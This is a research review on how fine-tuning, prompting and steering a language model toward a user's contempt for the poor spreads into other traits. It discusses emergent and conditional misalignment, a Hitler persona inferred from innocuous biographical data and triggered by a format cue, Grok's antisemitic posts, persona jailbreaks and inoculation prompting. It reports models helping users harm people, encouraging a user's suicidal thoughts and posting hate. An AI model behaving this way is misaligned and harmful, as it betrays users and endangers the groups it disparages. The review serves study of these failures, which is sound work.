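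Spitefulness is the closest of the 24 traits to the user's contempt. Training a model to be spiteful raised its compliance with harmful requests by 1.2, its punitiveness by 0.65 and its power-seeking by 0.43. Compliance here means giving practical help to someone who wants to harm, sabotage or retaliate against a particular person or group.

Training for spitefulness also increased other bad traits in these models, but the reverse effects were much weaker. Training for narcissism changed spitefulness by −0.05, and training for power-seeking changed it by 0.12.

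Training for some harmless traits also had bad effects. Training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and made models less agreeable and less caring toward the user. Cooperativeness might explain why the models complied more, but not why they became more punitive. Part of the effect may come from fine-tuning in general, since Qwen3.5-9B tended to become more compliant and less caring whatever trait it was trained for. Training for virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, raised spitefulness by 0.56.

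Spillover was usually much smaller than the intended change. For each successful run, Hunter and colleagues divided the average size of the change in the other traits by the change in the target trait. The median ratio was 0.27 across all methods of eliciting traits. Because the ratio averages across the other traits, it can be low even when one of them changed a lot.

### Three clusters of traits

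Hunter and colleagues ran a statistical factor analysis on 19 of the traits to look for groups that vary together. Three groups accounted for about half of the variation, and all three appeared in each model.

| Cluster | Traits that rise together | Traits that move the opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity | Narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy, claiming sentience, acquiring resources | |
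| Kindness | Agreeableness, caring about the user, caring about animals, virtue ethics | Punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| Principle | Honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | |

Honesty and spitefulness belong to different clusters of traits, so a model can become crueler without becoming less honest. But caring about the user is in the same cluster as spitefulness and moves in the opposite direction. Models that became harsher toward other people also tended to care less about their user, so a model tuned to be snobbish may also become less loyal to its user. This link is fairly loose because spitefulness fits its cluster less well than most of the other traits do.

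Many of these traits also go together in people. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 a summary of published correlations between human traits and had it use them to predict the spillover from training. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the measured spillover. The three models' results correlated with one another at 0.69, so the predictions based on human personality captured roughly half of what the models have in common.

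The predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the effects of training spitefulness on other traits, but −0.26 with the effects of other training on spitefulness. Correlations between traits in people are symmetric, so if narcissists tend to be spiteful, spiteful people also tend to be narcissists. But the effects of training can differ greatly depending on which of the two traits is trained.

These figures come from a single training run for each trait and method in each model. One judge model rated the answers. A second judge model mostly agreed with it, but the researchers only spot-checked the ratings against human judgment. Agreement between models may not show that the ratings are accurate, since Li and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.60 between a judge model's ratings of evil and people's ratings. The training examples also never isolated one trait. A spiteful answer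 may also be curt or overconfident, and those qualities may cause part of the spillover.

### A Hitler persona from harmless facts

Training examples can push a model toward a hateful character without containing anything hateful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions about personal details and tastes. Each answer was innocuous, but together they matched Hitler's biography. The questions all asked for a distinctive answer format, and the researchers mixed them with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for that format, it answered as Hitler would and became broadly misaligned.

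Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment. With the special format, the tuned models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the eight questions from the insecure-code experiment were misaligned. The second figure is hard to interpret because a model that had only learned to bring up Hitler might well do so when asked some of those questions, such as the ones about ruling the world and choosing historical dinner guests.

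Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that this is mostly what the model learned. A model trained on the biographical facts often claimed to be the chancellor of Germany when they asked it "Who are you?", but it was equally likely to answer Hitler when they asked "Who am I?" Someone playing Hitler would know that he was talking to another person. The version with the special format made the same mistake whenever a prompt used that format.

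They found similar contradictions in other narrowly tuned models. They asked each model 175 short questions, 20 times each, and had a judge model sort the answers into positions that no one person could sincerely hold together. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and the narrowly tuned versions of GPT-4.1 averaged more. In 20 answers to "Who are you? Describe yourself", the model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

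Like the results of Li and colleagues, this weakens the claim that narrow training gives a model one stable evil character. The persona selection model allows for a mixture of characters, but even that doesn't explain why the tuned model would take its user for Hitler. The disagreement matters for predicting behavior. Either kind of model would give users bad advice, but a coherent villain might pursue the same harmful aim in every conversation, while a muddled model would cause harm erratically.

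The experiment also raises a problem for developers who train an assistant on a user's habits and tastes instead of opinions. Removing everything hateful from the training data may not be enough, because the model may still infer what kind of person has those tastes. The risk is probably lower for a private individual than for Hitler, because the pretraining text contains a great deal about Hitler and presumably almost nothing about the user. The model could therefore infer only a type of person.

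### Traits likely to change with contempt for the poor

Spitefulness is the best available guide to what else would change in a model tuned toward contempt for the poor, although that contempt is narrower and the user shares it. The sizes of the changes below are in the units of Hunter and colleagues and assume training about as strong as theirs.

| Trait | Likely change | Confidence in the direction |
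|---|---|---|
| Helping users harm particular people | Up by about 1.2 | Fairly high |
| Punitiveness | Up by about 0.65 | Fairly high |
| Power-seeking | Up by about 0.4 | Low |
| Caring about the user | Down by an unknown amount | Low |
| Honesty toward the user | Little change | Low |

The most likely side effect is misuse. An assistant that scorns poor people would probably be more willing to help a landlord harass a tenant on benefits, and it would recommend harsher punishments for people in general. Evidence from role-play training suggests that some refusals would weaken whatever character the model was trained to play.

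Power-seeking is harder to predict, because it usually varies with grandiosity, and a contemptuous assistant need not think highly of itself. Honesty is also hard to predict, because the evidence conflicts. Dark Triad training made models lie more often, but they lied to a partner in a game and for their own gain. Steering left several kinds of deception unchanged. Neither experiment tested whether a model would mislead the user it was working for.

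These figures can't be converted into a misalignment rate, because a rise of 0.4 in power-seeking might mean that a few answers changed slightly or that a few became much worse. The developer can get a better forecast by first training another model on the same examples. Hunter and colleagues found that the effect of the same fine-tuning on other models predicted spillover better than any other method they tried, with a correlation of 0.71. A trial on a small open model would therefore show which traits to watch in the finished assistant, though not how much each will change.

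## Choosing where to put the user's values: prompt, steering vector or weights

Most of what researchers know about tuning models toward cruelty comes from fine-tuning, which changes the weights. A developer working for the user who despises the poor could instead describe the user's values in a system prompt, show the model a few example answers, or add a steering vector to its activations. If contempt spreads less to the model's other behavior with one of these methods than with fine-tuning, choosing that method would be an easy safeguard.

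### The case for prompts only

A strict version of this idea would allow objectionable values only in prompts. One reason is that prompts are easier to control. A developer can read a prompt, change one sentence and compare the answers, and can restore the original assistant by deleting the prompt. A developer can also switch off an adapter or a steering vector, but nobody can read one, so the developer has to test it to find out what it does. Tests can miss problems, because the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found in fine-tuned models often appeared only when a prompt resembled the training data.

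The other reason is that values in a prompt might spread less to other subjects. Fine-tuning favors any change to the weights that makes the examples more likely, including a general shift toward a nastier character. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the assistant's earlier training may keep its behavior on other subjects the same.

### The same examples in a prompt and in the weights

Graham and colleagues tested the second reason with the data used to train their political models. They put five random examples from a training set into the system prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to apply the same perspective and values to every topic. They repeated this with five different draws.

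The table shows how far political lean shifted on a scale from 0 to 1, where a negative number is a move to the right. The last two columns are approximate averages over ten topics outside the training data, such as criminal justice and medicine.

| Examples | Same subject, prompt | Same subject, fine-tuning | Other topics, prompt | Other topics, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-market economics | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.01 | −0.2 |
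| Interventionist economics | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.2 |
| Snobbish praise of classical music | 0.00 | −0.18 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Open-minded praise of popular music | +0.17 | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.15 |

On economics, five examples in a prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. On other topics, free-market examples in a prompt had almost no effect, while fine-tuning on them moved the model by about a fifth of the scale. But prompting with interventionist examples produced roughly 70% of the shift that fine-tuning did, and prompting with popular-music examples produced all of it.

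GPT-4.1 already leans left, so a few examples may be enough to move it further left, while moving it right may take training. Contempt for the poor also conflicts with an assistant's training, so it may behave more like the free-market examples. However, the two methods used different amounts of data, since the prompt held five examples and the economics models trained on 200 in four passes.

Graham and colleagues report that the methods differed most on the kind of answer that safety training normally suppresses. They also put examples of insecure code in a prompt and asked the eight questions from the original experiment. The prompted model's mean alignment score was 94.2 out of 100, compared with 87.8 for a fine-tuned model. More than half of the difference came from one question, about what the model would wish for.

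Telling a model to play a character can have a much stronger effect than showing it examples. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to claim that it was conscious, then tested it for 20 related attitudes, such as resenting humans or wanting more power. Each attitude appeared in 31.5% of answers on average. Graham and colleagues found an average of 27.4% when they put ten of the training examples in a prompt, and 82.3% when the prompt told GPT-4.1 to pretend to be conscious. Resentment of humans appeared in 22% of answers after fine-tuning and 100% with the instruction to pretend.

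Some of that may be acting, and the result doesn't hold for every character. When Graham and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to be a free-market economist, its tone changed a great deal, but its opinions on other topics changed less. Still, a developer who prompts an assistant to be someone who despises the poor can't assume the effect will be milder than that of fine-tuning.

### Side effects for the same amount of change

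Hunter and colleagues compared four ways of bringing out each of their 24 traits: a system prompt that asks for the trait, eight examples in the context, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's answers according to a judge model's rating of the trait.

The spillover from a system prompt had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the spillover from fine-tuning for the same trait. A developer could therefore use a prompt to estimate what training would do, though averaging the effects of fine-tuning for other traits predicted this equally well. Examples in the context predicted the spillover from fine-tuning well in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.67) but poorly in the finished assistant (0.16).

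That second forecast works because fine-tuning tends to change a model in the same ways whatever the target. Fine-tuning moved Qwen3.5-9B back toward its base version. Even training on examples designed to bring out no particular trait lowered its measured care for the user by 0.34 in the researchers' units. A prompt avoids this side effect because it doesn't change the weights.

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning had different patterns of side effects, with a correlation of only 0.42 between them. The side effects of reinforcement learning were also more symmetric. If rewarding one trait raised a second, rewarding the second tended to raise the first. A forecast based on this symmetry reached 0.56, compared with 0.18 for fine-tuning. One possible reason for these differences is that reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers, while the fine-tuning examples came mostly from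 another model and carried some of its habits. Hunter and colleagues point out that the persona selection model doesn't explain why the method should matter this much.

These results also weaken the claim that prompts have smaller side effects on other traits. For every method, the average side effect was 20% to 31% as large as the change in the target trait. A prompt strong enough to make an assistant as spiteful as fine-tuning does would probably have side effects of similar size. Prompts may seem safer partly because they change the target trait less.

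### Emergent misalignment without training

A prompt can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and colleagues showed that narrow, harmful example answers in the context could make a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that Afonin's team explains this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and that instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

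Liu and colleagues tested whether the effect came from the harmful text itself or from how the prompt presented it. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports in two forms. In one, each piece appeared as an assistant's answer to a question, and the prompt ended with a new question for the model to answer. In the other, the same text appeared as excerpts from documents to consult. They repeated this with ten sets of advice per field and asked 64 broad questions each time.

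When the model read the advice as documents, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned. Presenting the same advice as answers for the model to continue raised the rate by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. The gap was about as large on the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. For example, when a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model told them to cut off their existing social support if it had read the advice as answers, but recommended learning the language gradually and finding a community if it had read the advice as documents.

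Explicitly asking the model to continue the same pattern had an even larger effect. A log of harmful answers about finance produced a misalignment rate of 3.9% by itself and 52.3% with the request. With the request, even the documents produced a rate of 68.0%. The request produced no misaligned answers when attached to safe advice, so its effect depended on the harmful content.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would predict this result. A model that copies bad answers on request is arguably following its prompt. That explanation is less reassuring for a personalized assistant, because its prompt will usually contain a request to match the user.

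Several other models showed no gap, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Grok 4.1's gap was smaller, at 10.9 points for finance. Open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and faded in longer contexts as refusals increased. The risk depends heavily on the model, and a developer can measure it before choosing one.

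### User profiles and chat histories

These results suggest writing a user's profile as information about the user. A note that the user regards people on benefits as lazy resembles the documents in the experiment, while scornful sample answers with a request to reply in the same spirit resemble the condition that caused misalignment. The profile also needs an instruction on how to use the information, but the developer can limit that instruction to subjects where the user's value is relevant.

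Chat histories are harder to handle because they contain the assistant's own earlier answers. Liu and colleagues placed harmful advice in the history as real assistant turns and found at most 4.8% misaligned answers when the model wasn't asked to continue in the same way. When it was asked, the rate rose by about 45 percentage points in Gemini and reached 35.2% in Grok for finance. When the same text appeared as the output of a tool, such as a search, Grok stayed below 2%, but Gemini was affected as much as before. A contemptuous user could easily make such a request by telling the assistant to keep talking the way it did last week.

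Liu and colleagues tested two prompts that pressed the model to continue harmful text, and found misalignment rates of 40% to 56%. When they added a system message describing the text as untrusted evidence, the rate fell to zero in all four combinations of prompt and subject. They did not test this defense against attackers who adapt to it. A developer could also store a neutral summary of past conversations instead of replaying them word for word.

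Even a harmless user profile has side effects. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a profile of a user's circumstances and preferences, memories of earlier chats, or both. On average, the models' scores worsened by 61.7% for sycophancy, 45.9% for bringing up irrelevant personal details, and 41.7% for narrowing their suggestions. The sycophancy tests included disputes in which the user was clearly at fault. An assistant given its user's contempt only as background information may therefore still become too agreeable on other subjects, although this is a milder failure than hostility toward the user.

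### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is a public example of instructions going wrong. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, sometimes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update the previous evening had accidentally added outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

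xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible and named three. They told Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. xAI said that the line about tone made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. This resembles what Liu and colleagues later measured, since Grok received harmful text together with an instruction to continue in its manner.

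If xAI's account is right, the episode shows that a fault in a prompt can be quick to fix but hard to predict. The company found the cause within days, removed it and published the new system prompt. Tracing and undoing a similar fault in the weights would probably have taken longer. But none of the three lines mentions Jews or Nazis, and even someone who read them beforehand might have expected only a ruder chatbot.

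The account may also be incomplete. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reports that Grok had already repeated an antisemitic trope about Hollywood studios on July 5, two days before the update. In June, Musk had announced a rewrite of Grok and asked X users to suggest "divisive facts", and some replied with Holocaust denial. An expert quoted by PolitiFact said Grok had learned partly from posts on X. The faulty instructions may have brought out behavior that training had already made likely, and outsiders can't rule this out without access to the model and its training data.

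### Steering vectors

Like a prompt, a steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, but its effects are harder to anticipate. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models on insecure code. For each model, they averaged the difference between the tuned and original versions' activations on the same prompts, then added this average to the original's activations.

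Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models. On one standard set of harmful requests, Qwen3.5-27B's rate of harmful answers was 0% originally, 19.8% after fine-tuning and 23.3% with steering. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rates were 1.6%, 21.7% and 57.5%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect. In one series of tests, strengthening the vector raised the rate to a peak of 37.4%. Doubling the strength from there brought the rate down to 0%, but only because the answers had become incoherent.

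Despite the paper's title, these tests provide little evidence of broad misalignment, because they consist of harmful requests. They show that a steered model complies more often, which is a problem of misuse. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, using ordinary questions. They took a vector from the difference between unsafe and safe answers to medical questions and added it to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model then gave unsafe advice on other subjects, most often when they steered its middle layers. Steering can therefore cause at least one kind of broad misalignment. However, both studies took their vectors from models that fine-tuning had already made misaligned, so a vector for contempt might affect unrelated answers less.

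In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave four models about two dozen personas using a system prompt, a system prompt with example conversations, and steering vectors for ordinary personality traits such as agreeableness. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Model | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
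| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

No method was safest in every model. The figures for examples are low partly because the examples were harmless conversations, which made Llama slightly safer even without a persona. Steering may look safe in Gemma and Qwen because the researchers used the same steering strength in every model, which may have changed those two less.

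System prompts were also more predictable than steering. With prompts, the four models largely agreed on which personas were most dangerous, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. Steering did not follow that ranking. Llama complied with 3.8% of harmful requests when prompted with a conscientious and agreeable persona, and with 81.8% when steered toward the same persona. This seems to be partly because Llama's direction for conscientiousness points away from its direction for refusal. So a developer can't judge how safe a steering vector is from the name of its trait, and would need to test a vector for contempt separately in each model.

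### What a closer fit costs

Prompts reproduce a user's values somewhat less accurately than training does. Choi and colleagues compared their models' answers to a values questionnaire with the target profiles, after rescaling every value to run from 0 to 1. The mean squared error was 0.108 with the profile in a prompt and 0.076 after training, which correspond to typical errors of about 33% and 28% of the scale. The difference is about a quarter of a point on the original scale from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh, who used a newer model and a different measure, found almost no difference between a prompt and an adapter.

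Training fit the user's values better, but it also nearly doubled the rate of toxic output in a test by Choi and colleagues. A prompt barely changed that rate, though it raised negative portrayals of disfavored groups almost as much as training did.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a more general link between how well a model learns a behavior and how far the behavior spreads. They fine-tuned five open models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, varying the settings, and measured the rate of such answers in that field and in others. The two rates followed a line:

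Φ⁻¹(rate in another field) ≈ *α* + *β* × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training field)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The slope *β* measures how strongly the behavior spreads. With invented values of −0.8 for *α* and 0.6 for *β*, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of the medical questions would give them to 21% of the home repair questions. If training raised the first rate to 90%, the second would rise to 49%.

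For each pair of fields, all five models fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so settings that reduced the spread also reduced how much the model learned. Replacing full fine-tuning with an adapter barely changed the slope. Updating only the last few layers reduced the spread of unsafe answers, but sycophancy was about as common in other fields as in the training field, whichever layers the researchers updated. An assistant trained to praise its user's contemptuous opinions might therefore praise the user's other opinions almost as readily.

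A prompt can still make a model express an objectionable value very strongly. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) paired controversial topics with personas that hold strong values. Across five open models, average harmfulness scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.03 to 0.11 without a persona and from 0.42 to 0.65 with one. In one example, a model given the persona of a nationalist who wants to crush urban disorder describes visible homelessness as a symptom of decay that calls for overwhelming force.

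These scores overstate the danger of an average persona, because Shen and colleagues kept revising the topics and personas to find harmful answers. The scores also measure harm on the subject the persona cares about, so they show a model expressing the value it was given, not broad misalignment. But a rule that allows contempt for homeless people in prompts would do little to prevent an assistant from expressing it.

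### How much of the prompts-only rule survives

The best argument for the rule combines its two reasons. First, for an outlook that goes against the model's defaults, a few examples in a prompt changed the intended opinions almost as much as fine-tuning did and hardly changed other opinions. Second, if something does go wrong, the developer can inspect the text that caused it and remove it.

A critic can reply that prompts are safer mainly when they are weaker, so a user who wants real contempt will keep asking for a stronger prompt until it is no safer than the other methods. Hunter and colleagues found that side effects were about as large relative to the intended change with every method they used, and that an instruction to play a character affected other attitudes more than fine-tuning did. In some models, eight bad answers were enough to cause emergent misalignment.

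Values in a prompt can affect behavior beyond what the developer intended, but the developer still has control over them. Text in a prompt can't erode the assistant's earlier training, and any misalignment it causes ends when the developer removes it. The developer can also reduce the risk by choosing a model that resists bad examples and by presenting the user's values as information. The developer still has to test the assistant with the whole context it will receive, including the user's profile and chat history.

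The small gain in accuracy from training is also a weak reason to change the weights when the value is objectionable. A user who wants help setting priorities may benefit from an assistant that matches their values a quarter of a point more closely, but a more exact copy of someone's contempt seems unlikely to benefit anyone. A better reason would be evidence that prompts spread contempt as widely as training does when both make the assistant equally contemptuous. None of these studies made that comparison. It would require adjusting a prompt and an adapter until they produced the same amount of contempt, then asking both assistants about unrelated topics such as headaches and contracts.

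## Keeping the user's persona apart from the assistant's character

Fine-tuning stores the user's contempt in the same weights as the assistant's ordinary behavior. A developer who fine-tunes the model instead of prompting it has to hope that it expresses contempt when the user complains about the new homeless shelter but responds as usual when the user mentions a headache. Using an adapter that is switched on only for this user protects other users, but the contempt could still affect how the model answers this user on unrelated subjects.

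### What would count as separation

A developer can train the user's contempt for poor people together with a cue, such as a fixed line in the system prompt. Keeping the persona separate then requires two things. Without the cue, the assistant should answer as the original model would, even when a prompt resembles the training conversations. With the cue, it should express the contempt but still recommend the right dose of painkiller for a headache. A model can meet the first condition and fail the second if the cue makes it hostile on every subject.

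Inside the model, the features associated with contempt should be active only when the cue is present, and the features behind the assistant's care and honesty should stay active even then. Internal measurements are useful because they can give different results from behavioral tests. In OpenAI's experiments, for example, the toxic persona feature became more active before the model gave any misaligned answers.

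### The assistant's place among the characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default assistant among the many characters a model can play. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had them answer the same 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main ways in which the averages differed. The largest difference was nearly the same in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay toward one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters toward the other. The default assistant was close to the professional end. The researchers defined a direction that captures this difference:

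Assistant Axis = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean activation of the played roles)

Steering a model away from the assistant's character made it more likely to stop identifying as an AI and claim a human name and past. Steering it toward the assistant's character made it resist jailbreaks that assign it a harmful character. Without steering, those jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, while the same harmful questions asked without an assigned character got harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

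The models also drifted along the axis when nobody had asked them to play a role. In simulated conversations about coding and writing, they stayed near the assistant character, but they moved away from it when a user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant character.

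Distance from the assistant doesn't by itself make a character harmful. In Qwen 3 32B, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the model answered harmful requests more often after playing the demon. Across all the roles, distance correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

The researchers also tested a way to stop the drift, which they call activation capping:

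*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activations at one layer, *v* is the Assistant Axis, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations lie toward the assistant. If this value is below a threshold *τ*, the formula raises it to *τ*, and otherwise it changes nothing. With a threshold of 10, for example, a value of 7 becomes 10 and a value of 12 stays 12. Capping at several layers cut harmful answers to the character jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

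A cap would probably weaken the user's persona too, since pettiness and sarcasm are among the traits least like the default assistant in Llama. Applying the cap only when the cue is absent would help keep the persona out of ordinary conversations, but it wouldn't change how the model answers a question about a headache when the cue is present.

### What a persona shares with the assistant

A persona could replace the assistant's character or build on it. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, when it answered as itself, when it answered as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and when it wrote a story about a character. The researchers discarded features that were equally active in all three situations or depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

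In the middle layer studied, the assistant shared 44 features with the role-played personas but only 7 with the story characters. One shared feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of the samples for the assistant and for each persona, including the dog. Other features for typical assistant behavior, such as offering help, were less consistent. On average, features of this kind were active in 82% of the assistant's samples and 57% of the personas', and they were almost always inactive in stories.

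The personas differed from the assistant mainly in what they added, such as a childlike tone for the dog, and these additions became more specific in later layers. Most personas also activated features that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. When these features are active, the model speaks as a character instead of describing how it would play one. One such feature was active in nearly all the samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog, in 45% for the teacher, and in only 4% for the assistant. But it was active more often in the ordinary assistant when the user expressed strong emotion, reaching 23% for stress and 16% for anger. A user ranting about a homeless shelter might therefore push the model partly into character without any cue to role-play.

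If the persona and the assistant share a core, an assistant that plays a scornful character for a contemptuous user may keep some of its concern for that user. But if the two use the same features, training that alters those features to suit the persona will also alter them for the assistant. The researchers used four harmless personas and prompted them instead of training them, so a hateful persona may keep less of the core.

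Training may also weaken a model's ability to tell characters apart, which Costa and Vicente call persona-model collapse. When they asked untuned models to play a toxic character, the models' scores for care and fairness fell. Models tuned on insecure code kept high scores for both, and their profiles were less distinct overall. This looks more like a blurring of the model's concepts of "assistant", "helpful" and "harmful" than a switch to a villainous character. Both can happen at once, but if collapse is common, fine-tuning damages the ability a model needs to keep the user's persona apart from the assistant's character.

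### Inoculation prompting

The most direct attempt to attach a trait to a cue is inoculation prompting, which two groups described in October 2025. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when the model is deployed. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with a system prompt telling it to always speak Spanish. Without that prompt, the tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

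The persona selection model offers a reason why this should work. In the invented example earlier, one flawed answer raised the malicious assistant's weight from 1% to about 83%. Suppose the prompt now asks for flawed code, so the careful assistant would give a flawed answer 40% of the time and the malicious one 50%. The same answer then raises the malicious assistant's weight only to about 1.2%. According to Tan and colleagues, an instruction that makes the trait less surprising reduces the pressure to change the model's behavior everywhere, and the model may learn to show the trait only when something like the instruction is present.

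Their controls support this. Instructions that mentioned code but not flaws didn't reduce misalignment. In another test, they taught a model that a character named Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model it was Bob then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between a character named Alice and capital letters worked less well.

The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. A single instruction describing the assistant as malicious worked for all three. Without the instruction, the tuned models still showed the narrow behavior. For example, models tuned on insecure code kept writing it but rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. A developer of a contemptuous assistant wants a similar result, a model that is contemptuous but not broadly misaligned.

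Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method in four settings. The one most like contempt used persuasive but toxic replies from a debate forum on Reddit. Four of the five instructions made the tuned model less abusive than a comparison model that got only a safety instruction at the end. In general, instructions that brought out the trait more strongly before training also suppressed it better afterward, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave as if" the user was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" this were so.

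Both groups wanted a model without the trait, so they removed the instruction permanently. A personalized assistant would keep it, or something like it, in every conversation where the user wants contempt. How the model behaves when such an instruction is present therefore matters more here than it did to them. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code could bring broad misalignment back.

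### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues studied this problem systematically in April 2026. They took several methods that seemed to prevent emergent misalignment and tested the resulting models twice, once with the usual questions and once with prompts that resembled the training data. Misalignment that appears only in the second test is conditional misalignment.

| Training | Model | Misaligned, no cue | Misaligned, with cue |
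|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chats | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Insecure code requested for a class | GPT-4.1 | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| Hitler's biography, with inoculation | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

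In the recipe experiment, every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. The tuned model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, and it did as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. It did give some misaligned answers when the researchers changed the questions to involve seafood or the sea. The rate was 1.4% for a question about a seafood dinner with historical figures, 4.3% for one about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% for one from a user who was bored on a fishing trip. When the user was bored on a road trip instead, the model gave no misaligned answers.

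For the models trained partly on insecure code, the cue was a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string. Mixing in ordinary chats almost removed misalignment from normal conversation but did little to reduce it when the cue was present. GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the cue was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the training data and 22.3% when it made up 20%. Some misalignment remained even at 5%.

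Training on ordinary chats afterward worked much better. It left a rate of 0.4%, all from two of the eight questions. A developer might reasonably call that a success, although the original model's rate was zero.

The retest of the teaching control used classroom language, added to the questions, as the cue. That language didn't cause misalignment by itself, since models trained on secure code showed almost none with the same prompts. The added text even stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors.

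Inoculation against insecure code also left conditional misalignment, which harmless-sounding prompts could trigger. Telling the inoculated GPT-4.1 models to be truthful or direct made some of their answers misaligned, but the same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. Among the prompts with no request for malice, an instruction not to fear offending politically correct people had an especially strong effect. Its wording closely follows the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts.

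The Hitler experiment shows how much the outcome can vary. All the tests used the answer format that brings out the persona. The researchers inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In nine of them, the share of answers giving the name Hitler fell from 31% to almost zero without a system prompt, but it was nearly 100% under the training instruction. An instruction to be funny when role-playing had no effect on some of them and raised the rate to 90% in others. Even a prompt that forbade unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

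A second version came closer to separating the persona cleanly from the assistant's character. Its training instruction asked for answers that a well-known person of the twentieth century might have given. With this instruction, the persona disappeared in every model, and only prompts very similar to the instruction restored it. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two versions as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect.

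The leak was smaller when the training answers were closer to what the model would have written itself. When GPT-4.1 was trained on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers under the training instruction 21.6% of the time if another model had written the examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, prompts that only resembled the instruction had no effect. Including written reasoning in the examples also reduced the leak. These results suggest that a user's own messages would be risky training material, because the user doesn't write like the model.

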